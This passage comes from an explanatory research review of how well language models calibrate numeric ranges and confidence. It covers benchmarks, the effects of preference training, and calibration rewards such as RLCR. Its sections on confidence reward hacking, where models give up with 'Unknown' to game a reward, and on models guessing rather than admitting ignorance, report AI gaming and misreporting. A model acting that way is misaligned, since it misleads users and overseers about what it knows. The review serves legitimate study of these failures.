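All the models gave relatively wider ranges when their estimates were further from the truth. The width of a range is therefore some indication of how uncertain the estimate is, as it was for people in Yaniv and Foster's experiments. But the ranges widened too little, and how much they widened varied considerably between models.

Coverage also fell as the numbers grew. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several models' ranges contained less than half of the largest values. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models struggle with scale. Rounding may also contribute. A range of 2 to 4 deaths looks narrow even though its upper bound is twice its lower bound, but few forecasters would give a range of 2 to 4 million, which is just as wide in proportion.

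Three models also gave 80% and 95% intervals. They widened their ranges when asked for more confidence, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew as the requested confidence level rose.

When the prompt specified no confidence level, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Such prompts are closer to ordinary use, since few people asking about a renovation would request a 90% interval. Models sometimes give such ranges unasked. When asked for Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 estimated 4.76 million and added a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million.

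Developers let users set how much a model reasons before answering. The next table shows how this setting affected the coverage of 90% intervals when the models received background information but could not search.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
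| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Extra reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 most and GPT-5.1 not at all.

### Facts about populations

Coverage was much worse in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026). Bayesian elicitation means asking an expert for an estimate and its uncertainty, usually for use in a later statistical analysis. The researchers asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality, jobs and salaries, and requested 95% intervals. Depending on the model and the reasoning effort, the intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

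More reasoning effort produced wider intervals but no significant improvement in coverage. Using a larger model helped more, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6% coverage compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

These models had no search tool in the main experiment, and the researchers calculated the answers from raw data so that models could not recall a published figure. Some questions were also ambiguous. One asked what percentage of people from Germany are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", which depends on the researchers' cutoff. The same question asked for a "95% confidence interval", which for a survey result often means sampling error alone. A model that interpreted the term that way would give a very narrow range around a guess.

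Ambiguity can't explain all the misses, because many of the estimates were far off. On questions about percentages in a US health survey, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

*OpenEstimate* (2025), a benchmark of 178 statistics from three domains, also found that models' estimates were inaccurate and poorly calibrated. They were often no better than those a statistician could make from a handful of samples, and sometimes worse. Still, combining them with data usually gave more accurate results than starting with no information.

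### Ranges that agents calculate

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested several more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Twelve AI agents wrote and ran code to estimate how much one variable affects another and to give a 95% interval. The researchers had generated the data themselves, so they knew the true effects.

Of 2,231 intervals, 39% contained the true effect. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best pass rate on the benchmark's yes-or-no and similar questions, reached 46%. The tasks were hard by design. Coverage was 79% when the agents could observe every relevant variable directly, but 29% when they had to use the noisiest substitutes.

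Leban and colleagues classified 72.5% of the misses as well centered but too narrow. For half of these, the agent's interval needed to be at least 2.7 times as wide to include the true effect. Widened that much, a renovation range of 12 to 16 weeks would become roughly 9 to 19 weeks.

However, the 72.5% counted as well centered includes some estimates that were poor as well as overconfident. In one task, the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate was only a seventh of the true effect, but it counted as acceptable because the error measure divides by 1 plus the size of the effect, which makes errors on small effects look small.

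Half of the intervals that contained the truth would still have contained it at 44% of their width or less. So although the agents' ranges were too narrow overall, they were wider than necessary on some tasks.

These agents calculated their ranges instead of judging them by feel. Nearly all the analyses that the researchers examined, both failed and successful, used standard statistical formulas or repeated resampling of the data. These methods normally account for error from a limited sample, but not for error from a wrong model or a badly measured variable unless the analyst builds it in. The narrow intervals in CausalDS may therefore come partly from ordinary statistical practice.

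### More width, same coverage

Wider ranges do not always contain the truth more often. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to forecast how a planned change to a machine-learning system would affect its performance. The model gave 80% intervals, sometimes after reading only a description of the experiment and sometimes after also receiving a card meant to explain why the change should work.

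On 144 cases from a public collection of datasets, the cards made the intervals 21% wider on average. Coverage was 49.3% with the cards and 51.4% without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. More than half of the cards were empty because the step that extracted explanations had failed, so what the model learned from the explanations can't fully account for the added width.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the increase in width was even more out of proportion to the gain in coverage. With an explanation, the average interval for one performance measure grew from 0.295 to 2.796, more than nine times as wide, while coverage rose only from 48.8% to 51.3%. The interval score got worse because the added penalty for width exceeded the reduction in penalties for misses.

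The ten renovation jobs from the first section show how this can happen. If the assistant had answered 6 to 18 weeks for the kitchen instead of 6 to 8, the average width of its ten ranges would have risen from 1.8 to 2.8 weeks, but coverage would have stayed at 50% because the kitchen range already contained the true duration. A developer who checks only whether a model's ranges have widened could therefore mistake a few very wide ranges for better calibration.

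### Asking for 99%

Older, smaller models hardly responded to the confidence level requested. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (10^13). When the researchers asked for 99% intervals, coverage averaged about 65%, and it was broadly the same at lower confidence levels. Similarly, in Yaniv and Foster's 1997 experiments, asking people for 95% intervals did not make their ranges significantly wider than casual ones.

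Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain this. In their hypothesis, a model has a full distribution of possible answers but behaves as if it sees only a slice of it, containing a share β of the total probability. The slice falls in a different place each time the model answers. The model then gives a correct interval for the slice, so its coverage of the full distribution is

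coverage = β × confidence requested

If β is 0.65, a 99% interval covers about 64% of outcomes, and asking for still more confidence can never raise coverage above 65%.

A simpler account is that the model's beliefs follow a normal distribution with too small a spread. For comparison, the last column below assumes a spread 0.54 times the correct one, chosen to match GPT-4o-mini's coverage at the 90% level.

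| Confidence requested | GPT-4o-mini's coverage | Tunnel, β = 0.65 | Spread too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 63% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 71% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 84% |

The tunnel hypothesis fits better, but so does the possibility that the model ignores the requested percentage. Researchers can test the hypothesis further. If each answer comes from a different slice of the distribution, asking the same question many times should reveal the full distribution. For a 90% interval, one would take the 5% quantile of the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of the upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these quantiles approach the correct bounds for any value of β.

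They also found that GPT-4o-mini's internal probabilities, which it assigns to each possible next piece of text, implied more uncertainty than its stated ranges. The researchers asked the model for the power of ten as a single whole number and read the probabilities of its most likely answers. They then collected answers, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passed the requested confidence, and used the lowest and highest as a range.

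At the 90% level, these ranges contained the correct answer 85% of the time, compared with 63% for the ranges the model stated. At 99%, the figures were 90% and 64%. The interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 at the 90% level but improved at 95% and 99%.

### Widening ranges with past outcomes

A developer who knows how a model's earlier ranges turned out can correct its new ones with conformal prediction, which measures the errors of past ranges and widens later ones to match. Hobor and colleagues used a version in which the correction scales with each range's width. The ten renovation jobs can illustrate how it works.

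To calculate the error for each job, the developer takes the distance between the actual duration and the middle of the estimated range, then divides it by the range's width. The whole-flat estimate was 11 to 12 weeks and the work took 15, which is 3.5 weeks from the middle of a 1-week range, or an error of 3.5 widths. The basement's error was 2.5 widths, and no other job had an error above 1.5.

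The method then sorts the errors from smallest to largest and picks one based on the target coverage. For 90% coverage with n past jobs, it takes the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With the ten jobs here, that position is 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the method takes the largest error, 3.5. Every new range extends 3.5 times its original width on either side of its midpoint. An estimate of 10 to 12 weeks for another loft conversion becomes 4 to 18 weeks, and one of 3 to 4 weeks for a bathroom becomes 0 to 7.

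If the new job is the same kind of job as the ten old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven. It has a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest, so the widened range has about a 91% chance of containing the true duration. This holds no matter how overconfident the original ranges were.

Epstein and colleagues instead widened every range by the same amount at each end. That works for answers given as powers of ten but would work less well for renovations. The basement took 6 weeks longer than its upper bound, so the bathroom range of 3 to 4 weeks would become −3 to 10 weeks.

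The corrections brought coverage close to the target in both studies. In FermiEval, widening the ranges reduced GPT-4o-mini's interval score at the 99% level from 238 to 109, so the wider ranges were also better overall. For each model, effort level and dataset, Hobor and colleagues calculated a separate correction from 30% of the answers and tested it on the rest.

The guarantee is an average over many answers and doesn't necessarily hold for each type of question. A correction learned from questions about bathrooms may fail for basements or election forecasts. Models also need different corrections. Among CausalDS ranges that were well centered but missed the truth, the typical widening needed was 1.8 times for GLM 5.3 but six to eight times for GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B. Widening a range also adds no information about the quantity being estimated.

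### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Models also differ greatly in how often they give a definite answer when they don't know one. A definite answer to a question about a quantity is like a range with no width at all. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by a company that compares AI models, calculates a "hallucination rate" as

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial answers + questions not attempted)

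A model that gives a wrong answer every time it doesn't know the right one would score 100%, and a model that always admits it doesn't know would score 0%. In the October 2026 version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon scored lowest, at 4% and 11%.

In September, before a change to the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Results from before and after the change are not strictly comparable, but the change is unlikely to account for a gap between 4% and 51%. The fall from 92% to 51% also shows that the rate can differ a lot between one developer's models.

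When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests encourage guessing when they reward correct answers without penalizing wrong ones. Its own index subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. A model can therefore score well on the index by recognizing which facts it doesn't know, without being able to estimate how far off a number might be.

A model with a low guessing rate may still have poor coverage, and no known study has measured both on the same current models. Coverage can differ between models from the same developer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage in QuantSightBench, while Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest coverage of the four models in the benchmark's test of reasoning effort.

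## Does preference training cause the narrowness?

Current models give ranges that are too narrow, and most reward models give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. These findings suggest that raters' preferences cause the narrowness, but a finished model has gone through several kinds of training, and any of them could have narrowed its ranges. Comparing a model before and after preference training, or changing only the reward, gives better evidence.

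### Before and after

The best-known comparison, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), tested GPT-4 before and after post-training, which covers everything developers do after a model has learned to predict text. OpenAI gave both versions multiple-choice questions from MMLU and recorded the probability they assigned to each option. Before post-training, these probabilities generally matched how often an option was right. Afterward, the match was significantly worse. Both versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, so a loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the change.

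OpenAI trained GPT-4 on raters' choices, but it also used GPT-4-based classifiers to reward the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much of the change came from raters. The comparison also concerns internal probabilities, which users don't normally see.

The confidence that chatbots state to users may be better calibrated than the probabilities behind their answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 20 percentage points.

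For GPT-4, Tian and colleagues estimated the probabilities by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer appeared. On trivia questions, the error was 7.8 points for these probabilities and 2.4 for the confidence that GPT-4 stated. On science questions, the errors were closer, at 21.9 and 20.1, but asking GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each cut the error to 5.6. Claude 1 was an exception on the science questions, where its stated confidence had a larger error than its probabilities.

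Tian and colleagues also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's internal probabilities. They did not compare stated confidence before and after RLHF, so its calibration could also have worsened and still been better than that of the internal probabilities.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made that comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each MMLU question, they asked the models how confident they were in each of the four options. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

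| Measure of confidence | Before post-training | After, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the option | 6.2 | 22.0 |
| Probability of answering "true" when asked if the option is correct | 9.6 | 28.8 |
| Stated percentage | 39.3 | 60.8 |
| Stated level, from "very low" to "very high" | 34.0 | 50.1 |

The errors are large partly because three of the four options are always wrong. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every option would have an error of 75 points. Post-training made all four measures worse, but the stated percentages were already poor before post-training. Some of that early error may have occurred because the untuned models handled the request badly.

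These comparisons treat post-training as a single step. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) separated its stages by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was trained only to predict text, the second was also trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the third then went through DPO. The researchers asked each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

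This result suggests that preference training causes the narrowness, but Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on what raters like. Text prediction and supervised fine-tuning both use a proper scoring rule. If a model gives 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would improve its score, and training tends to find such easy improvements. Preference training maximizes a reward, so it has no similar pressure toward accurate probabilities.

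Even raters who care only about accuracy could therefore make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and each is right that often. If the rewards are 0.7 and 0.3 and τ is 0.1, the formula for the best trained distribution raises the odds in favor of the first answer from 2.3:1 to about 127:1. The trained model gives that answer 99% of the time, although the answer is still right only 70% of the time.

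That kind of overconfidence doesn't necessarily narrow a stated range. A model that answers "8 to 20 weeks" 99 times out of 100 has become more repetitive, but its range is as wide as before.

Other studies have found large calibration errors in models after DPO. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an error of 19.5 points for a version of Llama 3.1 8B, which further fine-tuning reduced to 2.4. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports 25.2 points for another version, and adjusting that model's confidence with the help of its pre-trained version reduced the error to 5.4. Most of the error was therefore reversible in both cases. But *BaseCal* (2026) notes that overconfidence can arise during instruction tuning as well as RLHF, and both models had gone through more than one stage of training, so DPO may not have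 caused all of the error.

### Changing only the reward

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for a bias toward confidence and then corrected it. They first asked language models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Llama 3 8B gave a broad spread of ratings before RLHF and mostly high ones afterward. Tulu 2 7B changed in the same way after DPO.

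The researchers then took pairs of answers from the original RewardBench and added a random confidence rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave an answer a higher score when it had a high rating than when the same answer had a low one, whether it was the better or the worse of its pair. They also preferred the worse answer much more often when it had a high rating and the better answer had a low one. The bias was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence rating.

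Raters may not have taught the reward models this bias. As Leng and colleagues point out, preference datasets generally lack explicit confidence ratings, so raters can rarely have compared "Confidence: 9" with "Confidence: 2". The reward models may have generalized from raters' dislike of hedges. They may also have inherited the bias from the language models they were built from.

The first of the two corrections, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. It makes four versions of each pair: the chosen answer with high and with low confidence, and the rejected answer with high and with low confidence. The reward model then learns to minimize

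−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

where r is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term is small when high confidence raises the reward of a chosen answer, and the second when it lowers the reward of a rejected one. Ordinary PPO training follows, using the corrected reward model.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence rating from the answer, has the reward model score what is left, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. The final reward is

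r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

where r is the score without the rating and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.4 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 with 90% confidence and 0.6 with 20%. The model therefore gains by being confident about answers that score above average and doubtful about the rest.

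Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C checks whether an answer is true. PPO-M treats the chosen answer as the one that deserves confidence, and PPO-C does the same for answers with above-average scores. If raters chose "11 to 12 weeks" over "8 to 20 weeks", PPO-M would train the reward model to favor high confidence in the narrow range.

Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 20,480 prompts. For PPO-M and PPO-C, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence rating. A control version used these same prompts and differed from PPO-M only in keeping the original reward model. The table gives Llama 3 8B's calibration error, in percentage points, when it answered without explaining its reasoning.

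| Test | Before PPO | Standard PPO | Control | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| Science exams | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |
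| Average | 42.6 | 41.1 | 45.9 | 37.5 | 33.4 |

PPO-M had a lower error than the control on all six tests, and the same was true for Mistral 7B. Changing only the reward model therefore changed how overconfident the trained model was. Conversational ability, as measured by MT-Bench, hardly suffered. Llama 3 8B scored 8.00 with standard PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

The control shows how much a biased reward can inflate a model's confidence. It solved 10.5% of the math problems and had an error of 89.5 points. These add up to 100, which is the result when a model rates its confidence 10 out of 10 every time. The same happened on the counting test, and the control came close to it on the other four tests.

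Standard PPO did much less harm. Llama 3 8B's calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, including those where it explained its reasoning, although Leng and colleagues describe standard PPO as worsening calibration. Better accuracy accounts for some of this drop. When the model reasoned through the math problems, its accuracy rose by 19 points and its calibration error fell by 18, so its stated confidence can hardly have changed. Mistral 7B's error rose on five of the six tests without reasoning, but never by more than 2 points.

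The difference between standard PPO and the control suggests that a reward model's bias matters most when training prompts call for the kind of answer the bias affects. If few prompts call for ranges, a reward model that scores wide ranges lower might have little effect.

The corrected models also became less confident without getting much better at recognizing their mistakes. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, Llama 3 8B was more confident in the right answer about 55% of the time before PPO and 56% after PPO-M, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. The equivalent for ranges would be widening every estimate by the same factor, as conformal prediction did with the ten renovation jobs.

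Leng and colleagues also adapted PPO-M's correction to DPO. On the test of common misconceptions, it cut Mistral 7B's error from 29.1 to 10.4 points. Ordinary DPO on the same additional data cut it to 21.2, so some of the improvement came from the data.

### Other possible causes

Some writers treat raters' preferences as the established cause. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that RLHF produces confident fabrication because it rewards satisfying users more than being right. DeVilling supports this with philosophical argument, published studies and a few example conversations, but no new data. In one example, a model with no access to shipping records says a package should arrive within 3 to 5 business days. DeVilling calls this fabricated, but a range drawn from typical delivery times could have good coverage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026)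 also relies on earlier studies for its claim that RLHF hurts calibration.

Models might instead have learned to give narrow ranges from human writing, reproducing the overprecision that Yaniv and Foster observed in people. Their internal probabilities could still be well calibrated as predictions of what a person would write, including the person's mistakes. If imitation is the main cause, models should already give overly narrow ranges before preference training, and the training should change them little. If raters' preferences are the main cause, coverage should fall during preference training.

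The evidence on stated confidence partly fits both explanations. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found large errors in stated percentages before post-training, as the imitation explanation predicts, but the errors were larger afterward. Llama 3 8B was also highly overconfident before PPO, when it had learned from example answers but not from raters' choices.

Another possibility is that models learn to guess because developers optimize them for tests that give no credit for "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. They compare models to students who bluff on exams, writing "September 30" when they know only that something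 happened in autumn.

If this explanation is right, changing how tests score answers would change the models even if raters kept the same preferences, and models would be too precise mainly on questions with one accepted answer. It is less clear why such tests would narrow a 90% interval, since a test that accepted any range containing the truth would reward very wide ones. Kalai and colleagues argue from theory and the scoring rules of existing benchmarks, and did not train models under different rules.

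RLHF and DPO have also reportedly reduced some false statements, including conspiracy theories. When raters recognize a falsehood, they can evidently push models toward accuracy.

The rewards used to train reasoning could have a similar effect without any raters. A model rewarded only when its final answer is correct gains nothing by reporting doubt. If this is the cause, overconfidence should appear or persist in models trained on mathematics and code without preference data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) provides some support. It reports training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data with several methods. Supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration, but GRPO, a reinforcement learning method common in reasoning training, reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy only by making the model more accurate.

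Reasoning alone doesn't seem to cause the narrowness. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text were underconfident when they reasoned through math problems. On grade-school problems, the models' most common answer was nearly always right, even though they gave it in far fewer than 100% of attempts.

Finally, a model's internal probabilities may reflect reasonable uncertainty that it expresses badly in numbers, as in Epstein and colleagues' "perception tunnel" hypothesis. If so, ranges calculated from those probabilities should cover the truth better than the ranges the model states, with or without preference training. Epstein and colleagues found this gap in GPT-4o-mini, and the models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' table had it before post-training. But Tian and colleagues often found that chatbots' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities,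 so the problem may depend on the model and on how researchers ask.

How a question is presented affects the confidence a model states. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own or as the user's. The models stated confidence about 18 points higher, on average, when the answer appeared to be their own. Because the answer was the same, the difference can't reflect how likely it was to be right.

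### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these before-and-after studies measured the coverage of numeric ranges. To do so, researchers could start with one base model and questions about events that happened after its training data ended. They would already know the outcomes, so they wouldn't have to wait to score the answers. They would first teach the model to answer with 90% intervals, using examples of many widths to avoid favoring narrow ones.

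Raters would then choose between pairs of ranges with the same midpoint but different widths. Half the raters would see the outcome before choosing, and half would not. Everything else would stay the same, including the questions, the pairs, the training method and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The researchers would train one copy of the model on each group's choices and measure coverage and width on new questions. They could also train a third copy on exam questions, with rewards based on whether its answers are correct instead of on raters' choices.

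| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer narrow ranges when they can't see outcomes | Coverage falls below the starting model's in the copy whose raters saw no outcomes, and is higher in the copy whose raters saw them |
| Imitation of human text | The starting model's ranges are already too narrow, and ratings without outcomes hardly change them |
| Tests or right-or-wrong rewards | Ranges become narrower in the copy that trained without raters |
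| Difficulty expressing uncertainty in numbers | Ranges calculated from a model's internal probabilities have good coverage, but its stated ranges don't |

Several of these results could occur together, and their sizes would show how much each cause contributes. With 1,000 new questions and coverage around 75%, chance would typically shift the difference between two copies by about 2 percentage points. Training results can also vary between runs, so the researchers would need to train each version several times.

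Raters who see outcomes might still push coverage well below 90%. Suppose they always choose a range that contains the truth over one that doesn't, and the narrower range when both contain it. If they compare a range with 50% coverage and a wider one with 90%, both contain the truth half the time, and the narrow one wins those comparisons. Only the wide one contains it in another 40%, and both miss in the last 10%. The honest 90% range therefore wins at most half of the comparisons, and usually fewer. Each choice records only which range won, so a miss by ten weeks counts no more than a miss by one.

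## Rewards for calibrated answers when the truth is already known

A developer can reward honest uncertainty without waiting for a renovation to finish. If a model trains on questions whose answers are already known, a program can immediately check each answer and compare the result with the model's stated confidence, so no human rater is needed. Most research of this kind trains the probabilities that models state, but some trains models to adjust how detailed their answers are, which is closer to choosing the width of a range.

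### Paying for accurate confidence

To give models a reason to admit doubt, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a second term to the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model answers a question, reflects on how uncertain it is, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

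R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared gap is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule for probabilities.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that outputs a confidence of 0.6 receives a reward of 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. A model that outputs 1.0 receives 1 or −1, for an average of 0.20. The right-or-wrong reward would average 0.6 for both.

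If a model's answer has probability p of being right and it reports p as its confidence, it earns p² on average, so it still gains by finding a better answer. Damani and colleagues prove that expected reward is highest when the model gives the most probable answer and reports that answer's probability as its confidence.

The RLCR experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. One copy was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. One or both of those paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Another copy was trained on 15,000 math problems. The table compares RLCR with the right-or-wrong reward and gives calibration errors in percentage points.

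| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, right-or-wrong | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, right-or-wrong | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 | 3 |
| HotpotQA | six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 46 | 21 |
| Math | math | 72.9% | 72.7% | 26 | 10 |
| Math | five other question sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 49 | 25 |

The reward mattered more than the instruction to reflect. Giving the same instruction to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards reduced its HotpotQA error only from 37 to 34 points. Removing the reflection step from the RLCR model raised its error from 3 to 9 points.

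RLCR also made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% under the right-or-wrong reward. Leng and colleagues' corrected reward model, which did not use known correct answers, had barely improved this separation.

The loss in accuracy can be larger with other models. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated RLCR on three models trained on math. RLCR lowered math accuracy, compared with the right-or-wrong reward, by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, it reduced calibration error from about 50 points to between 20 and 28. Their own method, which also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning, reduced the error to between 16 and 19.

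### When a model gains by being wrong

RLCR works only if the two parts of its reward are in balance. If a developer doubled the squared-gap penalty to put more weight on calibration, a model that honestly reported its chance p of being right would earn p(2p − 1) on average. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, that is −0.08. The model could do better by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence, which is certain to be wrong but earns 0.

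*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. With the doubled penalty, giving up raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. If the developer instead adds a logarithmic score to the correctness reward, the threshold rises to about 65%.

The researchers tested these predictions on Qwen 2.5 3B. The table shows the model's accuracy on a modified HotpotQA, in which they made some questions harder by removing relevant sources, and on medium-difficulty problems from DeepMath, a set of advanced math questions.

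| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| RLCR with doubled penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled penalty cut accuracy by more than half on the hard HotpotQA questions but by only about a sixth on the easy ones, as we would expect if the model gave up where it was least likely to succeed. On another set of math problems, however, the doubled penalty changed accuracy by less than half a point, even on problems the model usually got wrong. So an incentive to give up doesn't always make a model give up, and Tan and colleagues don't determine when it will.

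They also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence without encouraging wrong answers. One of them gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true chance is 60%, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by about 0.08, and stating 40% lowers it by about 0.04. Under RLCR, either error lowers it by 0.04. Models trained on rewards of this kind generally became less overconfident. But the reward described above cut accuracy on the medium DeepMath problems to 22.6%, although in theory it gives a model no reason to answer wrongly.

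### Habitual confidence values

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model states during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to many math questions from three open models, ten per question. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a stated confidence below 50%, and even most of the wrong answers had high confidence.

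Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its calibration error but didn't make its confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model mostly shifted among a few habitual confidence values, which brought its average confidence closer to its average accuracy. From an easier math test to a harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

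Wang and colleagues explain this with a standard reinforcement learning result. The push toward a confidence value equals the probability that the model states it, multiplied by how much better that value scores than the model's average. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says "95%" almost every time and "30%" once in a thousand. The average Brier penalty is 0.63 for 95% and 0.21 for 30%, so the push toward 30% is about 0.001 × 0.42, or 0.0004. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.11, or 250 times as strong.

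Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence to the average of the question's success rate and the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value, but learns to imitate the reasoning only from right answers.

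With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error fell from 14.5 to 8.6 points on math and from 31.2 to 18.2 on general questions. Accuracy rose by almost 2 points on both. CalibSFT also lowered the calibration error of the four other reinforcement learning methods the researchers tried.

A model that habitually gives narrow ranges could have the same problem. If it never answers "8 to 20 weeks" during training, training can't reinforce that answer, however well it would have scored. The equivalent of CalibSFT would be to first teach the model to give ranges of many widths.

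### Giving less detail

A model can also express uncertainty by leaving out details. "Einstein was born in 1879" in effect gives a one-year range, while "March 14, 1879" narrows it to a day. Ordinary question sets often accept only the most specific answer, so Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) built one that accepts several levels of detail. When the question is who wrote the novel *The Golden Gate*, it accepts "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist". They also proposed DRAG, a method that samples several answers from a model and returns the most specific statement consistent with them.

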